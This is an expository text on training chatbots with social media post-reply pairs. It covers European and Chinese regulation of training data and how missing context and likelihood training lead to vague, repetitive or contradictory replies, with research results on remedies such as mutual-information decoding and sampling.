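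For the first time, the commission used its power to ask the Irish High Court for an urgent order. On 8 August X agreed to suspend its use of the data, as the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) records. The judge remarked that X seemed to have accepted that extra safeguards were necessary, but had not put them in place until months after the processing began. On 4 September X made its undertaking permanent and the court struck out the case (Data Protection Commission, 2024). The settlement dealt with posts from those three months and produced no ruling on whether a company may train a chatbot on public posts in general.

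The commission asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, how far developers process personal data at each stage of building and running a model, and how regulators should assess the legal ground for doing so. The Data Protection Commission (2024) welcomed the board's opinion that December. Under the opinion, regulators decide case by case whether a trained model is anonymous. If it isn't, the GDPR applies to the model as well as to the corpus it was trained on.

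In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train the Grok models. The inquiry also covers transparency and purpose limitation, the rule that a company may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. That rule matters for post-reply pairs because someone who answers a friend's post may not expect the reply to become a training example. According to the commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), X had answered several rounds of queries and the commission was still gathering information at the end of the year. The commission does not appear to have announced a decision since. In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a separate inquiry into sexualised images made with Grok.

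The commission's dealings with LinkedIn suggest what it might accept. LinkedIn told the commission in March 2025 that it planned to train AI models on its European members' data. After the commission raised concerns, LinkedIn reduced the amount of data and the period it would cover, explained the opt-out more clearly, and strengthened its measures to exclude users under 18. It also added filters for pages and groups likely to contain sensitive information, such as trade union content. The commission then decided that it did not need to intervene further for the time being, though it did not approve the training or find it lawful. So the commission does not treat all training on members' data as unacceptable, although LinkedIn consulted it months in advance and X introduced its safeguards late.

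A different issue arose in November 2026 over Grok Bot, an AI agent that carries out tasks for users. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) relays a Politico report that X had trained AI models on information the bot had gathered about other people, who had not necessarily used it themselves. The Irish regulator asked X to stop, and X confirmed that it had suspended the practice. The report does not specify whether the information came from public posts, private messages or elsewhere, so the question about public replies remains open.

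The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools and AI model* (2026), published on 4 December, mainly concerns private messages. Several companies had planned to train models on material that agents and similar tools extracted from users' private messages, but they have now committed not to. The commission calls such training a serious intrusion that is "not compliant with the GDPR". It has reached no such conclusion about public posts. The companies are unnamed, as Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* points out, so it is unclear from the statement whether X was among them.

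The statement also covers special category data, such as information about health, which has extra protection under EU law. Companies may train on such data only if they comply fully with the GDPR. This could matter for public pairs too, because a reply that wishes someone luck with chemotherapy reveals a diagnosis, and a filter that looks only for names and phone numbers would miss it.

### Weibo's terms and China's rules on training data

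In September 2017, Weibo revised its user agreement to bar users from scraping its content, or letting anyone else scrape it, without the company's written permission. Many users took this as a claim to own their posts. Weibo replied that users kept the copyright to their posts and that it wanted to stop other platforms from taking content.

A Beijing court had already sided with Weibo in a dispute with Maimai, a professional networking app that had obtained Weibo users' profile details. Its 2016 judgment required three permissions when one company obtains data through another's API. The user must agree to the platform's collecting the data, the platform must agree to share it, and the user must agree to the second company's use. Under that test, the platform's permission alone is not enough, though the case concerned competing businesses and does not settle what a university may do.

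China's Personal Information Protection Law is more permissive about information that is already public. It allows others to process such information within a reasonable scope unless the person has expressly refused, but requires consent if the processing would have a major effect on the person's rights. Whether a developer may train a chatbot on Weibo comments therefore depends largely on whether that use counts as reasonable.

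China also regulates what the training text contains. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. It is based on TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. Under that document, a developer must assess a source before collecting from it and reject it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. The developer must then check the collected data against the same limit before training.

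TC260-003 adds a test of the final training data. Reviewers check a random sample of at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% must pass. Developers must also run keyword filters and classifiers on at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of that data must pass.

A source the size of STC, with 4.4 million pairs, could contain 220,000 harmful ones and still meet the 5% limit. The Chinese definition of harmful content is wider than the one dialogue researchers generally use, since it includes political material, such as calls to subvert the state, as well as pornography and violence. A low failure rate under these rules therefore does not measure how many replies are insulting. The main Weibo corpora date from 2013 to 2020, before any of these rules existed.

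### Open access and user control

The argument for open access is that outside researchers need the training data to find out why a chatbot misbehaves, for example whether it learned to insult people from users' replies. Under X's present terms, the company and its chosen partners can train large models on its posts, but independent groups cannot repeat the work. Closed access also favours whoever already holds the data, without giving the people who wrote the posts any more say in how they are used.

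The people who wrote the replies did not volunteer for research, and a researcher's good intentions do not replace their consent. They may have written for a few dozen followers, and some later deleted what they wrote. Once a full-text corpus is online, nobody can recall every copy. An opt-out helps only those who hear of it in time, and many of X's European users did not hear in time in the summer of 2024.

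Researchers' access to posts and users' control over them conflict most directly over deletion. Researchers need a fixed corpus to repeat an experiment exactly, but removing the posts that users delete changes it. They can still compare models if only the tuning and test data stay fixed. Sordoni and colleagues used 4,232 triples for tuning and testing, each with two speakers, so at most 8,464 people wrote them. A team could realistically ask that many people for permission to keep and share their messages, but not everyone who wrote the other 29 million triples. For training data on that scale, it would still have to choose between access and control.

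## What a single exchange leaves out

A post-reply pair records what two people wrote, but often not the reason for the reply. People also respond to things outside the text, such as an earlier remark, a photo, a private joke or the day's news. Such a reply makes sense to someone who knows the context, but a network trained on the pair receives only the text, which does not explain the reply.

Wang, Lu and colleagues give four of the seven replies to the Hawaii post as examples of self-contained replies, because a stranger can follow them. These include the request for photos and the complaint from the lab, but not "When will be your talk?", which depends on the conference.

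### Four kinds of missing context

Earlier messages are the most obvious loss. In a Twitter exchange that Sordoni and colleagues use as an example, one user wishes another "good luck" because the opening message mentioned "your game". A corpus that keeps only the last two messages loses the mention of the game, so nothing explains the "good luck". Teams that pair posts only with direct comments mostly avoid this problem, since nothing comes before the post. But some comments under a Weibo post answer another comment instead of the post, and a post can itself be obscure, like "Three down, two to go", which Wang, Lu and colleagues quote.

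The same gap arises when people use chatbots. *Detecting Context Dependent Messages in a Conversational Environment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a chatbot that predicts rain and a user who asks "Why do you think so?" A system that considers only this question might answer "because I love you", which would be reasonable in another conversation.

Two people's shared history is harder to recover, because they may never have written it down in public. *Image-Grounded Conversations* (Mostafazadeh, Brockett and colleagues, 2017) includes a Twitter thread in which one user posts a picture with the word "Smile", another asks "Why are you so obsessed with me?", and the first answers "Oh pls". This may be banter between friends, but we can't tell from the picture or the text. The question about the talk in Hawaii likewise depends on what one colleague knows about another. Twitter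 users also sometimes share an imagined scene, typing "waves goodbye and leaves" between asterisks instead of saying goodbye. Models trained on Twitter often answer such role-play well, but most people don't chat this way elsewhere.

Images and links also drop out of a text corpus. In another thread from Mostafazadeh and colleagues, a parent posts a photo of boys on bikes with the words "My son is ahead and surprised!", and someone asks whether he won the race. Only the photo shows that there was a race. By June 2015, 28% of tweets contained an image. When a post includes a link, people may be replying to the linked article or video rather than to the post's own words. Wang, Ke and colleagues deleted web addresses from the messages in LCCC, so the corpus no longer shows where a link was.

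Replies that depend on current events go out of date. In a Weibo pair that Wang, Ke and colleagues list as noise, one user complains that there is nothing good on television, and another recommends the drama *Nirvana in Fire* because its finale is about to air. The recommendation was useful only for a short time in 2015. Twitter conversations also often refer to recent news, so a program would have to identify the event and look it up before it could reply sensibly.

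### How often context is missing

Mostafazadeh and colleagues estimate from a random sample that prior history between the users affects about 46% of Twitter conversations. They do not give the sample size, and the sample apparently came from their own dataset, which is unusual. Each conversation starts with an image and continues with a question, and the users had taken part in at least 30 exchanges within three months. Such regular users probably know the people they talk to better than most users do, so the figure may be too high for Twitter as a whole.

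Li, Wu and colleagues measured how often a message depends on the one before it. They took messages from the middle of reply threads and hid the responses. Three judges decided whether someone would need the earlier conversation to answer each message, and the majority vote set the label.

| Platform | Messages judged | Needed the earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Weibo, first sample | 1,000 | 41.2% |
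| Weibo, second sample | 3,000 | 49.1% |
| Twitter, first sample | 1,000 | 44.0% |
| Twitter, second sample | 1,000 | 46.4% |

The second samples are probably more typical, because the first came from collections dominated by stock phrases, in which each distinct Twitter message had an average of 63 responses. All four samples exclude posts that open a conversation, so the results apply to pairs cut from longer threads and to what a chatbot receives after its first reply. They do not mean that nearly half of all post-reply pairs are incomplete.

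Most microblog conversations consist of one post and one reply, so a single pair leaves out no earlier messages. Researchers at NTT reported in 2011 that more than 90% of Twitter conversations consist of two tweets. The share was 69% in the 1.3 million conversations that Ritter, Cherry and Dolan collected over two months in the summer of 2009, and about two thirds in the raw Weibo data for LCCC.

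These figures count conversations, however, and long conversations contain more replies than short ones. About half the conversations in the cleaned LCCC-base are single exchanges, but 6.4 million of its 13.3 million replies have at least two messages before them. Cutting the corpus into pairs of neighbouring messages would therefore remove context from nearly half the replies. Even an exchange of two tweets can depend on other kinds of context, such as a private joke or last night's match.

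### How hidden causes lead to invented facts

When the reason for a reply is missing from the data, likelihood training averages over all the possible reasons. Let $x$ be the post, $y$ the reply, and $z$ whatever the corpus leaves out, such as the purpose of a trip. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training moves the network towards

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,z)$$

The right-hand side weights the probability of the reply under each hidden circumstance by how common that circumstance is among people who write such a post.

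Suppose, as an invented example, that one in ten people who post about their first day in Hawaii is there for a conference, and that a fifth of the replies to those people ask about their talk. The network should then give such questions a probability of 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. If the chatbot samples its replies from these probabilities, it will ask one user in fifty about a talk. Nine out of ten of those users will have no talk to give, because the network has no information about who is at a conference. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would only make the 2% estimate more precise. To fix the error, the corpus would have to include people's reasons for travelling.

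Places, festivals and times enter replies in the same way. In another pair listed as noise in LCCC, a user writes that the holiday is nearly over. The reply mentions the Spring Festival and a wish to go straight back to "the island city", though the post names neither. A network trained on many such pairs learns to name a festival or town when replying to a post about a holiday, but not how to find out which one applies.

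CDial-GPT, the chatbot that Wang, Ke and colleagues trained on LCCC, answered a post about things every food lover must know by asking why the other person was still awake in the middle of the night, and whether they were trying to tempt it. The post gives no time of day. People on Weibo can see when a post appeared, so the training data may well contain many sensible complaints about food posts at midnight. *Pchatbot* stores the time of each message, so developers could partly fix this problem by supplying those times to the network.

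The chatbot also commented on things it could not see. In one post, a user wrote that a pizza box had turned into a laptop stand and called it very cool, presumably above a picture or video. CDial-GPT replied that this could really work but was not very practical. The reply fits the post, and a reader would assume its writer had seen the picture or video.

Missing context leaves a measurable trace in the data. Li, Wu and colleagues gathered all the responses to each repeated message in 5.9 million Twitter exchanges and 3.1 million Weibo ones. The message "why" occurred 2,196 times on Twitter, and its most common response, "I am kidding", only seven times. "Good night" occurred 644 times, and 91 of the responses were simply "Good night" or "Goodnight". To measure this spread, they used the entropy of the words in the responses:

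$$E=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the fraction of words in the responses that are word $i$. The entropy $E$ would be 3 if the responses used eight words equally often, and 0 if they used only one word. A simple cut-off on $E$ agreed with the judges on 72.6% of the Weibo messages and 70.5% of the Twitter messages, compared with 58.8% and 56.0% for calling every message independent of context. Entropy is a useful but rough sign of missing context, since an open question can draw varied answers even when no context is missing.

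The decoding method affects how often a hidden cause produces a false statement. A chatbot that always picks the most probable reply would rarely ask about the talk, but it would tend to give replies that fit almost any situation.

### Repetition and contradiction in longer conversations

People who talk to a chatbot for several turns expect it to follow the conversation and remember its own answers. Wang, Ke and colleagues published a conversation in which CDial-GPT does neither. The user writes about failed love and complains of always being the loser. The chatbot answers, "I love you, just as I love you." When the user tells it to come off it, the chatbot repeats the user's words exactly. The user then tells it to stop copying, and it replies with a muddled sentence that again reuses some of the user's words.

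In a second test, two copies of the same model discussed the meaning of life. The first said it was to live better than you imagine. The second answered "Maybe", and the first then repeated its sentence almost word for word.

This fault cannot be blamed on single exchanges alone, because CDial-GPT was trained on LCCC-large, in which about 40% of the conversations have more than two messages, and it received the earlier messages as input. Two published conversations are also too few to show how often the fault occurs.

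Repetition has at least one other cause. Fedorenko, Smetanin and Rodichev (2017), who worked on the chatbot Replika, describe an "echoing problem" in retrieval systems, which tend to give high scores to replies that resemble or repeat the user's message. They reduced it by training their system on wrong replies that were hard to tell from right ones. The same bias towards similar words made the translation software of 2011 repeat the soup post, and longer conversations in the training data would not necessarily remove it.

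Missing context has a clearer link to contradictions. For *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) trained a network on about 25 million three-message Twitter exchanges and asked it similar questions in different words. Its answers gave its home as Los Angeles, then Madrid, then England; its age as 16, then 18; and its field of study as both psychology and English literature. Each answer is plausible because some Twitter user could have given it, but the training had combined the answers of 74,003 people as if they came from one speaker.

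Training on pairs makes inconsistency worse because the person who replies has written nothing earlier in the exchange, so the corpus contains no example of anyone staying consistent from one message to the next. Three-message exchanges give a model a little more to learn from, but few people repeat a personal detail, such as where they live, within three messages.

Li, Galley and colleagues tried to distinguish the speakers by having the network learn a list of numbers for each user during training and use that list when choosing every word. Users who write alike end up with similar numbers, so if two users both sound British and one has said he lives in the UK, the network can also give a suitable answer about where the other lives.

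Perplexity fell from 47.2 to 42.2. To test consistency, the researchers wrote 24 pairs of related questions, such as whether someone is vegan and whether they eat beef, and collected answers for 20 randomly chosen users per pair. Five judges compared each pair of answers with the ordinary network's. Excluding ties, the judges rated the new network at least somewhat more consistent in 56.7% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. One simulated user still claimed to live in Jakarta, Indonesia, and to come from England. The researchers call the gains "not spectacular".

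In 2025, researchers were still working on keeping language models consistent when they play a given person over a long conversation. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a second language model to read the conversation so far and list any earlier lines by the same speaker that clearly conflict with the new one. This check requires a record of who said what over many turns, which a corpus of anonymous pairs lacks.

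### Evidence on whether more context helps

Sordoni and colleagues tested how much one earlier message helps in choosing a reply. They took up to 1,000 candidate replies for each conversation from a translation system and a retrieval system, neither of which used the earlier message, and re-ranked them in two ways. The first counted the words that each candidate shared with the earlier message and with the current one. The second added the score of a neural network that took both messages as input. The table gives the results in BLEU, which measures how much the word sequences in the chosen replies overlap with those in replies that people judged suitable. BLEU runs from 0 to 100, but scores for conversation are always low. Random replies scored 0.33 and human ones 6.08.

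| Source of the candidates | Original ranking | With shared words | With shared words and the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation system | 3.60 | 3.98 | 4.44 |
| Retrieval system | 1.51 | 3.41 | 4.24 |

Human annotators also preferred the new rankings. Across the 2,114 test conversations, they favored the full system over the original translation system by 3.1 percentage points and over the retrieval system by 5.3, roughly a vote of 53 to 47. Human replies beat the translation system with shared words by 13.6 points, so adding one earlier message closed only a small part of the gap with human replies.

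Not all of this improvement came from context. The shared-word counts also covered the current message, which the retrieval system had never compared with its candidate replies, and Sordoni and colleagues say these matches mattered a great deal for retrieval. They attribute the translation system's gain mainly to matches with the earlier message, so the rise from 3.60 to 3.98 is the best estimate of how much context helped.

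Mostafazadeh and colleagues ran a similar comparison for images. They trained networks on 250,000 Twitter threads and tested them on conversations that paid workers had held about photos. Seven people rated each output from 1 to 3. Including the photo raised the best score for asking a question about a photo and its caption from 1.46 to 2.28, while human-written questions scored 2.68. It raised the best score for answering such a question only from 1.24 to 1.49, while human-written answers scored 2.75. The researchers had chosen photos that showed events, so pictures would probably help less with ordinary tweets.

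Extra context can also mislead a model. Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that has just mentioned a basketball game might answer "what time is it now" with something about basketball. They did not test this, but Sordoni and colleagues' system made comparable mistakes. Given two messages about eating bass, it produced a reply about Chuck Bass, a character in a television series. It also contradicted its context. After one user had written "good, but angry!", it wrote "i'm not angry!!" on that user's behalf.

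The 2011 study from NTT gives more reason to doubt that training requires longer conversations. The NTT researchers trained conversational models on two-tweet exchanges alone and found them comparable to models trained on longer conversations. Earlier work had used only longer conversations because researchers thought a model needed to see more than one exchange.

This does not contradict the result of Sordoni and colleagues, because they kept the conversations the same and measured whether a system chose better replies when it could use an earlier message, whereas the NTT study compared training sets. The NTT result is easiest to understand for models like the one that Ritter, Cherry and Dolan described in 2010, which sorted tweets into kinds of conversational move and learned the usual order of the moves. Such a model can learn from pairs that an answer tends to follow a question, because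 it needs only neighbouring messages. It does not have to write the answer, which may depend on what the two people were discussing earlier.

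## Why models trained on pairs give vague replies

Early neural chatbots answered many posts with "I don't know", "me too" or "haha". Researchers call these replies generic because they fit almost any post and say little. Missing context is part of the cause, since a network that isn't given a post's photo has no basis for a specific remark about it. But generic replies would be common even if every pair made sense on its own, because people answer the same post in many different ways and most early systems looked for the single most probable reply.

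### One post, many replies

In the STC corpus, each post has about twenty replies, which can differ as much as those to the Hawaii post. *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) gives six example replies to the remark "I would add Metropolis to the list". One praises the background art, another the director, and a third asks whether the film is based on a book.

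Likelihood training makes a network divide its probability among all the replies people might give. Specific replies differ from post to post and from person to person, so each gets a tiny share. A generic reply occasionally appears under all kinds of posts, and each occurrence adds to the probability of the same few words.

Suppose "haha" has a probability of 0.05 after a certain post and the most probable specific reply has a probability of 0.01. Nineteen people in twenty would write something other than "haha", but they would write hundreds of different things. A program that always picks the most probable reply will therefore answer that post with "haha" every time.

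In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) measured a similar exaggeration in a network trained on film subtitles. Only 0.45% of the subtitle sentences contain "I don't know", yet four stock replies, two of them beginning with those words, made up 32% of the network's output. When asked "How old are you?", the network ranked "I don't know" above "Twenty-five". Their Twitter network responded well to simple messages like "How are you doing?", but its replies became duller as messages grew more complex. It replied "I have no idea what you're talking about" to a user who was waiting with biscuits for a friend.

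The same thing happens on Weibo. Ruan, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *Condition-Transforming Variational Autoencoder for Conversation Response Generation*, examined an ordinary network's top five replies to each of 512 posts. Only 22.9% of these replies were unique, and 92.6% matched a reply in the training data word for word. Although the network could in principle compose new sentences, it mostly reused old ones, as a retrieval system does.

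### What "over 75%" means for the Neural Responding Machine

Vague replies can also make a chatbot look better than it is. Shang and colleagues reported that their network, the Neural Responding Machine, gave appropriate replies to "over 75%" of posts. They tested it on 110 Weibo posts that were not in the training data. Five judges, each with at least three years' experience of Weibo, read replies from five systems in random order and imagined that they had written the posts themselves.

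The judges marked a reply as suitable if it was clearly natural and appropriate, and as unsuitable if it was ungrammatical, illogical or off topic. They used "neutral" for generic replies and for replies that fit only in a particular situation. For example, one user complained that there were always eight players in Italy's penalty area. The judges marked a reply calling this typical Italian defending as suitable. They marked "Unbelievable!" as neutral because it is generic, and a remark that the score was still 0:0 as neutral because it depends on the state of the match.

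| System | Suitable | Neutral | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with one summary of the whole post | 34.0% | 28.9% | 37.1% |
| Network that weights the post's words afresh for each word of the reply | 36.0% | 34.5% | 29.5% |
| Network that does both | 39.3% | 37.1% | 23.6% |
| Retrieval | 29.8% | 38.7% | 31.5% |
| Translation | 5.6% | 20.0% | 74.4% |

The headline figure of 76.4% combines the best network's suitable and neutral replies. Only 39.3% were suitable. The paper does not divide the neutral replies into generic and situation-dependent ones, so the share of vague replies could be anything up to 37.1%. From the first network in the table to the third, the share of unsuitable replies fell by 13.5 percentage points, but the share of neutral replies rose by 8.2 points.

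These percentages are also imprecise. With 110 posts, the margin of error on the 39.3% could be as much as nine points either way. The judges' agreement on the best network was 0.309, usually described as fair, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Shang and colleagues removed trivial replies such as "wow" before training, but still noticed that their networks tended to reply in general terms and rarely mentioned names or dates. This helps the networks avoid errors like the one in the retrieved reply about Professor Li's course, which gave the wrong name.

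The network had learned more specific replies too. When the researchers searched much more widely and kept the best reply for each possible first word, the network gave five quite different replies to a post about a first day as a vegetarian. One advised the user to eat up so as to have enough energy for a diet, and another invited the user to follow a Weibo account for tips on living longer.

### Explanations that blame the network's probabilities

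The way the program picks a reply can produce vague replies even if the network's probabilities are perfectly accurate. Some researchers think that training also distorts the probabilities.

Wu and colleagues divide the task into choosing the reply's words and putting them in order. If $S$ is the set of words in the reply $y$, then

$$-\log P(y\mid x)=-\log P(S\mid x)-\log P(y\mid S,x)$$

When the replies to a post have little in common, the model's safest choice is the few words that recur across them, such as "I" and "film", rather than rarer ones such as "background" or "director". Wu and colleagues argue that the ordering term depends mainly on which word orders are usual in the language, and hardly at all on the post. Training would therefore favour common words in a common order. Their derivation treats each word as an independent choice, whereas in a real network each word depends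 on the earlier ones, so the derivation makes the tendency plausible but does not prove it.

Models can give generic replies even when the corpus doesn't contain many replies to the same post. In one study that used pairs from Douban group chats, 70% of the training posts had only one reply, but generic replies were still a problem. This is presumably because a network treats similar posts alike and so learns from the replies to all of them together.

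*Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) connects the problem to over-confidence, in which a network gives the words it ranks highest more probability than the data justifies. *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss* (2019) attributes the over-confidence to unbalanced training, in which common words appear in far more examples than rare ones. If this is right, a better way of picking replies would solve only part of the problem.

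### The mutual-information rule

Li and colleagues kept the ordinary network but changed how the program picks a reply. Their rule penalises replies that would be probable whatever the post:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_y\{\log P(y\mid x)-\lambda\log P(y)\}$$

$P(y)$ is the probability of the reply when the post is ignored, and $\hat{y}$ is the reply with the highest score. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When $\lambda$ is 0, the rule picks the most probable reply, as before. When $\lambda$ is 1, it ranks replies only by how much more probable the post makes them, a quantity called pointwise mutual information.

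To continue the example, suppose "haha" has a probability of 0.04 across all posts, and the specific reply has a probability of 0.0001. With natural logarithms and a weight of 0.5, the scores are:

| Reply | Probability given the post | Probability overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.05 | 0.04 | −3.00 + 1.61 = −1.39 |
| Specific | 0.01 | 0.0001 | −4.61 + 4.61 = 0 |

The specific reply now scores higher because the post makes it 100 times as probable as usual, but makes "haha" only 1.25 times as probable. With these numbers, any weight above about 0.27 reverses the original choice.

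The rule can also favour nonsense, because a garbled sentence has a low overall probability. Suppose the network mistakenly gives a garbled reply a probability of 0.0001 after this post, and the reply's overall probability is one in a billion. Its score is −9.21 + 10.36, or 1.15, which is higher than the score of either sensible reply. Li and colleagues found that the rule still selected some ungrammatical replies in practice, although in theory a weight below 1 should prevent this, because the first term ought to penalise bad grammar more heavily.

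They tried two remedies. One applies the penalty only to the first few words of the reply, which largely determine the rest, and adds a term for length. The other relies on Bayes' theorem, which turns the rule into an equivalent one:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_y\{(1-\lambda)\log P(y\mid x)+\lambda\log P(x\mid y)\}$$

The new term, $P(x\mid y)$, measures how well one could guess the post from the reply. A reply like "haha" scores low because it gives almost no clue to the post. A program cannot calculate this term until a reply is complete, so it first uses beam search to list candidates from the ordinary network, then re-ranks them with a second network trained to predict posts from replies. The candidates are usually grammatical, but if they are all dull, re-ranking still yields a dull reply. Li and colleagues tuned the weight instead of fixing it at 0.5, choosing it and a weight for length to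 give the best BLEU score.

The networks were trained on 23 million Twitter exchanges, each including one message before the post, and tested on 2,114 conversations. In the table, distinct-1 measures how varied the words in the replies are, and distinct-2 measures how varied the two-word sequences are.

| System | BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with beam search | 4.31 | 0.023 | 0.107 |
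| Network taking the most probable word each time | 4.51 | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| Rule with penalty on the first words | 4.86 | 0.033 | 0.175 |
| Rule with re-ranking | 5.22 | 0.051 | 0.270 |
| Translation | 3.60 | 0.098 | 0.351 |
| Translation re-ranked by a neural network | 4.44 | 0.101 | 0.358 |

With re-ranking, the reply to the user with the biscuits became "I'll send you a pic when I get home xx". Judges compared systems on 1,000 of the test conversations, with five judges for each pair of replies. The re-ranking rule had an average advantage of 0.11 over beam search and 0.29 over translation, and both differences were statistically significant. However, the judges were told to prefer specific replies to generic ones, and the rule is designed to produce specific replies. The test set also favoured interesting human replies, so dull output was bound to score lower on BLEU.

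Other groups found smaller gains. In *Generating Multiple Diverse Responses for Short-Text Conversation* (2018), Gao, Bi and colleagues had three people judge each system's top three replies to 200 Weibo posts and 200 tweets. On Weibo, the rule did no better than beam search, with 4.1% of replies rated good against 4.3%. On Twitter, it raised the share from 3.8% to 4.7%. On Douban, Wu and colleagues found that it increased informative replies from 27.0% to 28.2%. In a Twitter test by Xu and colleagues, judges rated 51.7% of the replies chosen by the rule as acceptable but possibly uninformative, and only 16.6% as informative. The rule helps a little, but seems unable to do much when the candidates come from a network that already tends to produce dull replies.

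### Measuring diversity with distinct-n

Distinct-*n* is the number of different *n*-word sequences in a system's replies, divided by the total amount of text. Suppose a chatbot gives three replies, "I see", "I see" and "nice photo". They contain six words in total and four different words, so distinct-1 is 4/6, or 0.67. They also contain two different two-word sequences. Li and colleagues divide by the total number of words, so they would report a distinct-2 of 2/6, or 0.33. Other researchers divide by the total number of two-word sequences, which is three, and would report 2/3, or 0.67.

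Distinct-*n* also depends on the size of the test. Every reply adds to the total number of words, but later replies add fewer new ones because many of their words have already appeared. Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, found that distinct-*n* falls with more text even when people wrote all of it. Researchers should therefore compare systems only on the same test posts.

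Replies can have a high distinct score without being relevant. In the Twitter results above, the translation systems have the highest distinct scores, but human judges clearly preferred the replies chosen by the re-ranking rule. *Diversifying Dialogue Generation with Non-Conversational Text* (Su, Shen and colleagues, 2020) tested a system that answers Weibo posts with stored forum comments, proverbs and lines from books. Its distinct-2 score was 0.492, higher than the 0.452 of real Weibo replies, but judges found only 12% of its answers relevant.

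Distinct-*n* also does not capture meaning, since "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue" mean the same thing but use different words. Gao and colleagues therefore asked people to count how many of the three replies to each post were fundamentally different. Beam search averaged only 0.68 different replies per post on Weibo. An average below one suggests that the judges did not count replies that were irrelevant or ungrammatical.

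### Removing the most generic pairs

Developers can remove the pairs that teach vagueness instead of changing how the program picks replies. Csaky and colleagues find these pairs automatically by their entropy, which is also a rough sign of missing context. A reply's entropy measures how evenly the reply is spread over the posts it answers, so it is 0 if the reply appears under only one post and high if it appears under many. They calculate a post's entropy the same way from the replies it received. They then remove pairs with a high-entropy reply, a high-entropy post, or either.

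The main test of entropy filtering used DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 everyday English conversations. Removing the 7% of pairs with the highest-entropy replies improved scores on 16 of 17 automatic measures. Grouping sentences with similar meanings first, so that variants of "How are you?" would count together, worked less well because the groups were unreliable.

The results on 220,000 Twitter pairs were weaker. Reply filtering removed only 1.8% of the pairs. BLEU rose slightly, but distinct-2 fell from 0.0062 to 0.0046, compared with 0.53 for human replies. Some of the measures are doubtful here, because replies drawn at random from the training data scored higher than the network on the strictest version of BLEU. Csaky and colleagues left human evaluation to future work, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the Twitter chatbot improved.

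The method also suits some corpora better than others. A post with twenty different replies has an entropy of log₂ 20, or about 4.3, well above the cut-offs of 1 used for DailyDialog and 0.5 for Twitter. Either cut-off would remove most of the STC corpus if applied to posts, but very little if applied to replies. The corpus's 4,435,959 pairs contain 4,308,211 different replies, so at most about 6% of pairs can have a reply that occurs more than once. Networks trained on this corpus still reply vaguely, perhaps because they learn from many slightly different versions of the same empty remark, which an exact match would miss.

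### Models that represent several possible replies

Another approach is to select the kind of reply before generating it. A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) draws a list of random numbers and generates a reply from both the post and those numbers, so a different draw can produce a different reply to the same post.

Ruan and colleagues found that this raised the share of unique replies on Weibo from 22.9% to 97.8%. Five judges compared the CVAE with an ordinary network on 50 posts. They judged the CVAE's replies more informative in 79.6% of comparisons and the ordinary network's in 6.4%, with no significant difference in fluency. But in the Weibo test by Gao and colleagues, 29.8% of a CVAE's replies were acceptable, compared with 44.6% for beam search. The two groups built their CVAEs differently. Ruan and colleagues also generated 50 replies to each post and used a separate model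 to help pick those that matched the topic, which may account for much of their success.

Xu and colleagues found that, on Twitter data, a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) gave more informative replies than the mutual-information rule (23.1% against 16.6%), but also more bad ones (36.0% against 31.7%). They concluded that randomness can make replies interesting but also leaves them uncontrolled.

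Two groups replaced the random numbers with choices people can read. Gao and colleagues had their model pick a word to guide each reply. During training, the model did well if its reply matched any one of the human replies to a post, rather than the average of them all. For a post about an earthquake in Tianjin, the guiding word "earthquake" led to "Oh my god, that's terrible!" and "Tianjin" led to "My Tianjin, my hometown". On Weibo, 20.9% of the model's replies were good, compared with 4.3% for beam search. On Twitter, the figures were 7.9% and 3.8%.

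Xu and colleagues instead specified five properties of the reply, including its length, its specificity and whether it asks a question. On Twitter data, judges rated 33.2% of the replies informative. Supplying the properties of the real reply also cut perplexity from 70.2 to 38.6. Some of that drop is expected because the length of a reply reveals where it ends, but it also suggests that much of a network's uncertainty is about what kind of reply to give.

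Wu and colleagues kept a single reply but changed the training. For each pair, they also drew random replies from the corpus and penalised the network unless it scored the real reply higher than the random ones by a set margin. Generic replies are common, so they often appear among the random ones, and the training lowers their probability. On Douban, the share of informative replies rose from 27.0% to 36.4%, a much larger gain than the mutual-information rule produced on the same data.

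### Sampling in place of beam search

The easiest remedy is to choose each word at random according to the network's probabilities. In the invented example, a program that did this would say "haha" once in twenty replies, as people do. Nucleus sampling, a common version, draws only from the most probable words whose probabilities add up to a set total, such as 90%, which avoids very unlikely words.

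Su and colleagues compared several methods on four million Weibo pairs. Three people judged the replies that two of the methods gave to 500 posts. For real Weibo replies, only the automatic measures are available.

| Method | Distinct-2 | Relevant | Interesting | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.050 | 32% | 11% | 76% |
| Mutual-information rule | 0.069 | – | – | – |
| Beam search that favours varied candidates | 0.054 | – | – | – |
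| CVAE | 0.061 | – | – | – |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.074 | 46% | 19% | 78% |
| Real Weibo replies | 0.452 | – | – | – |

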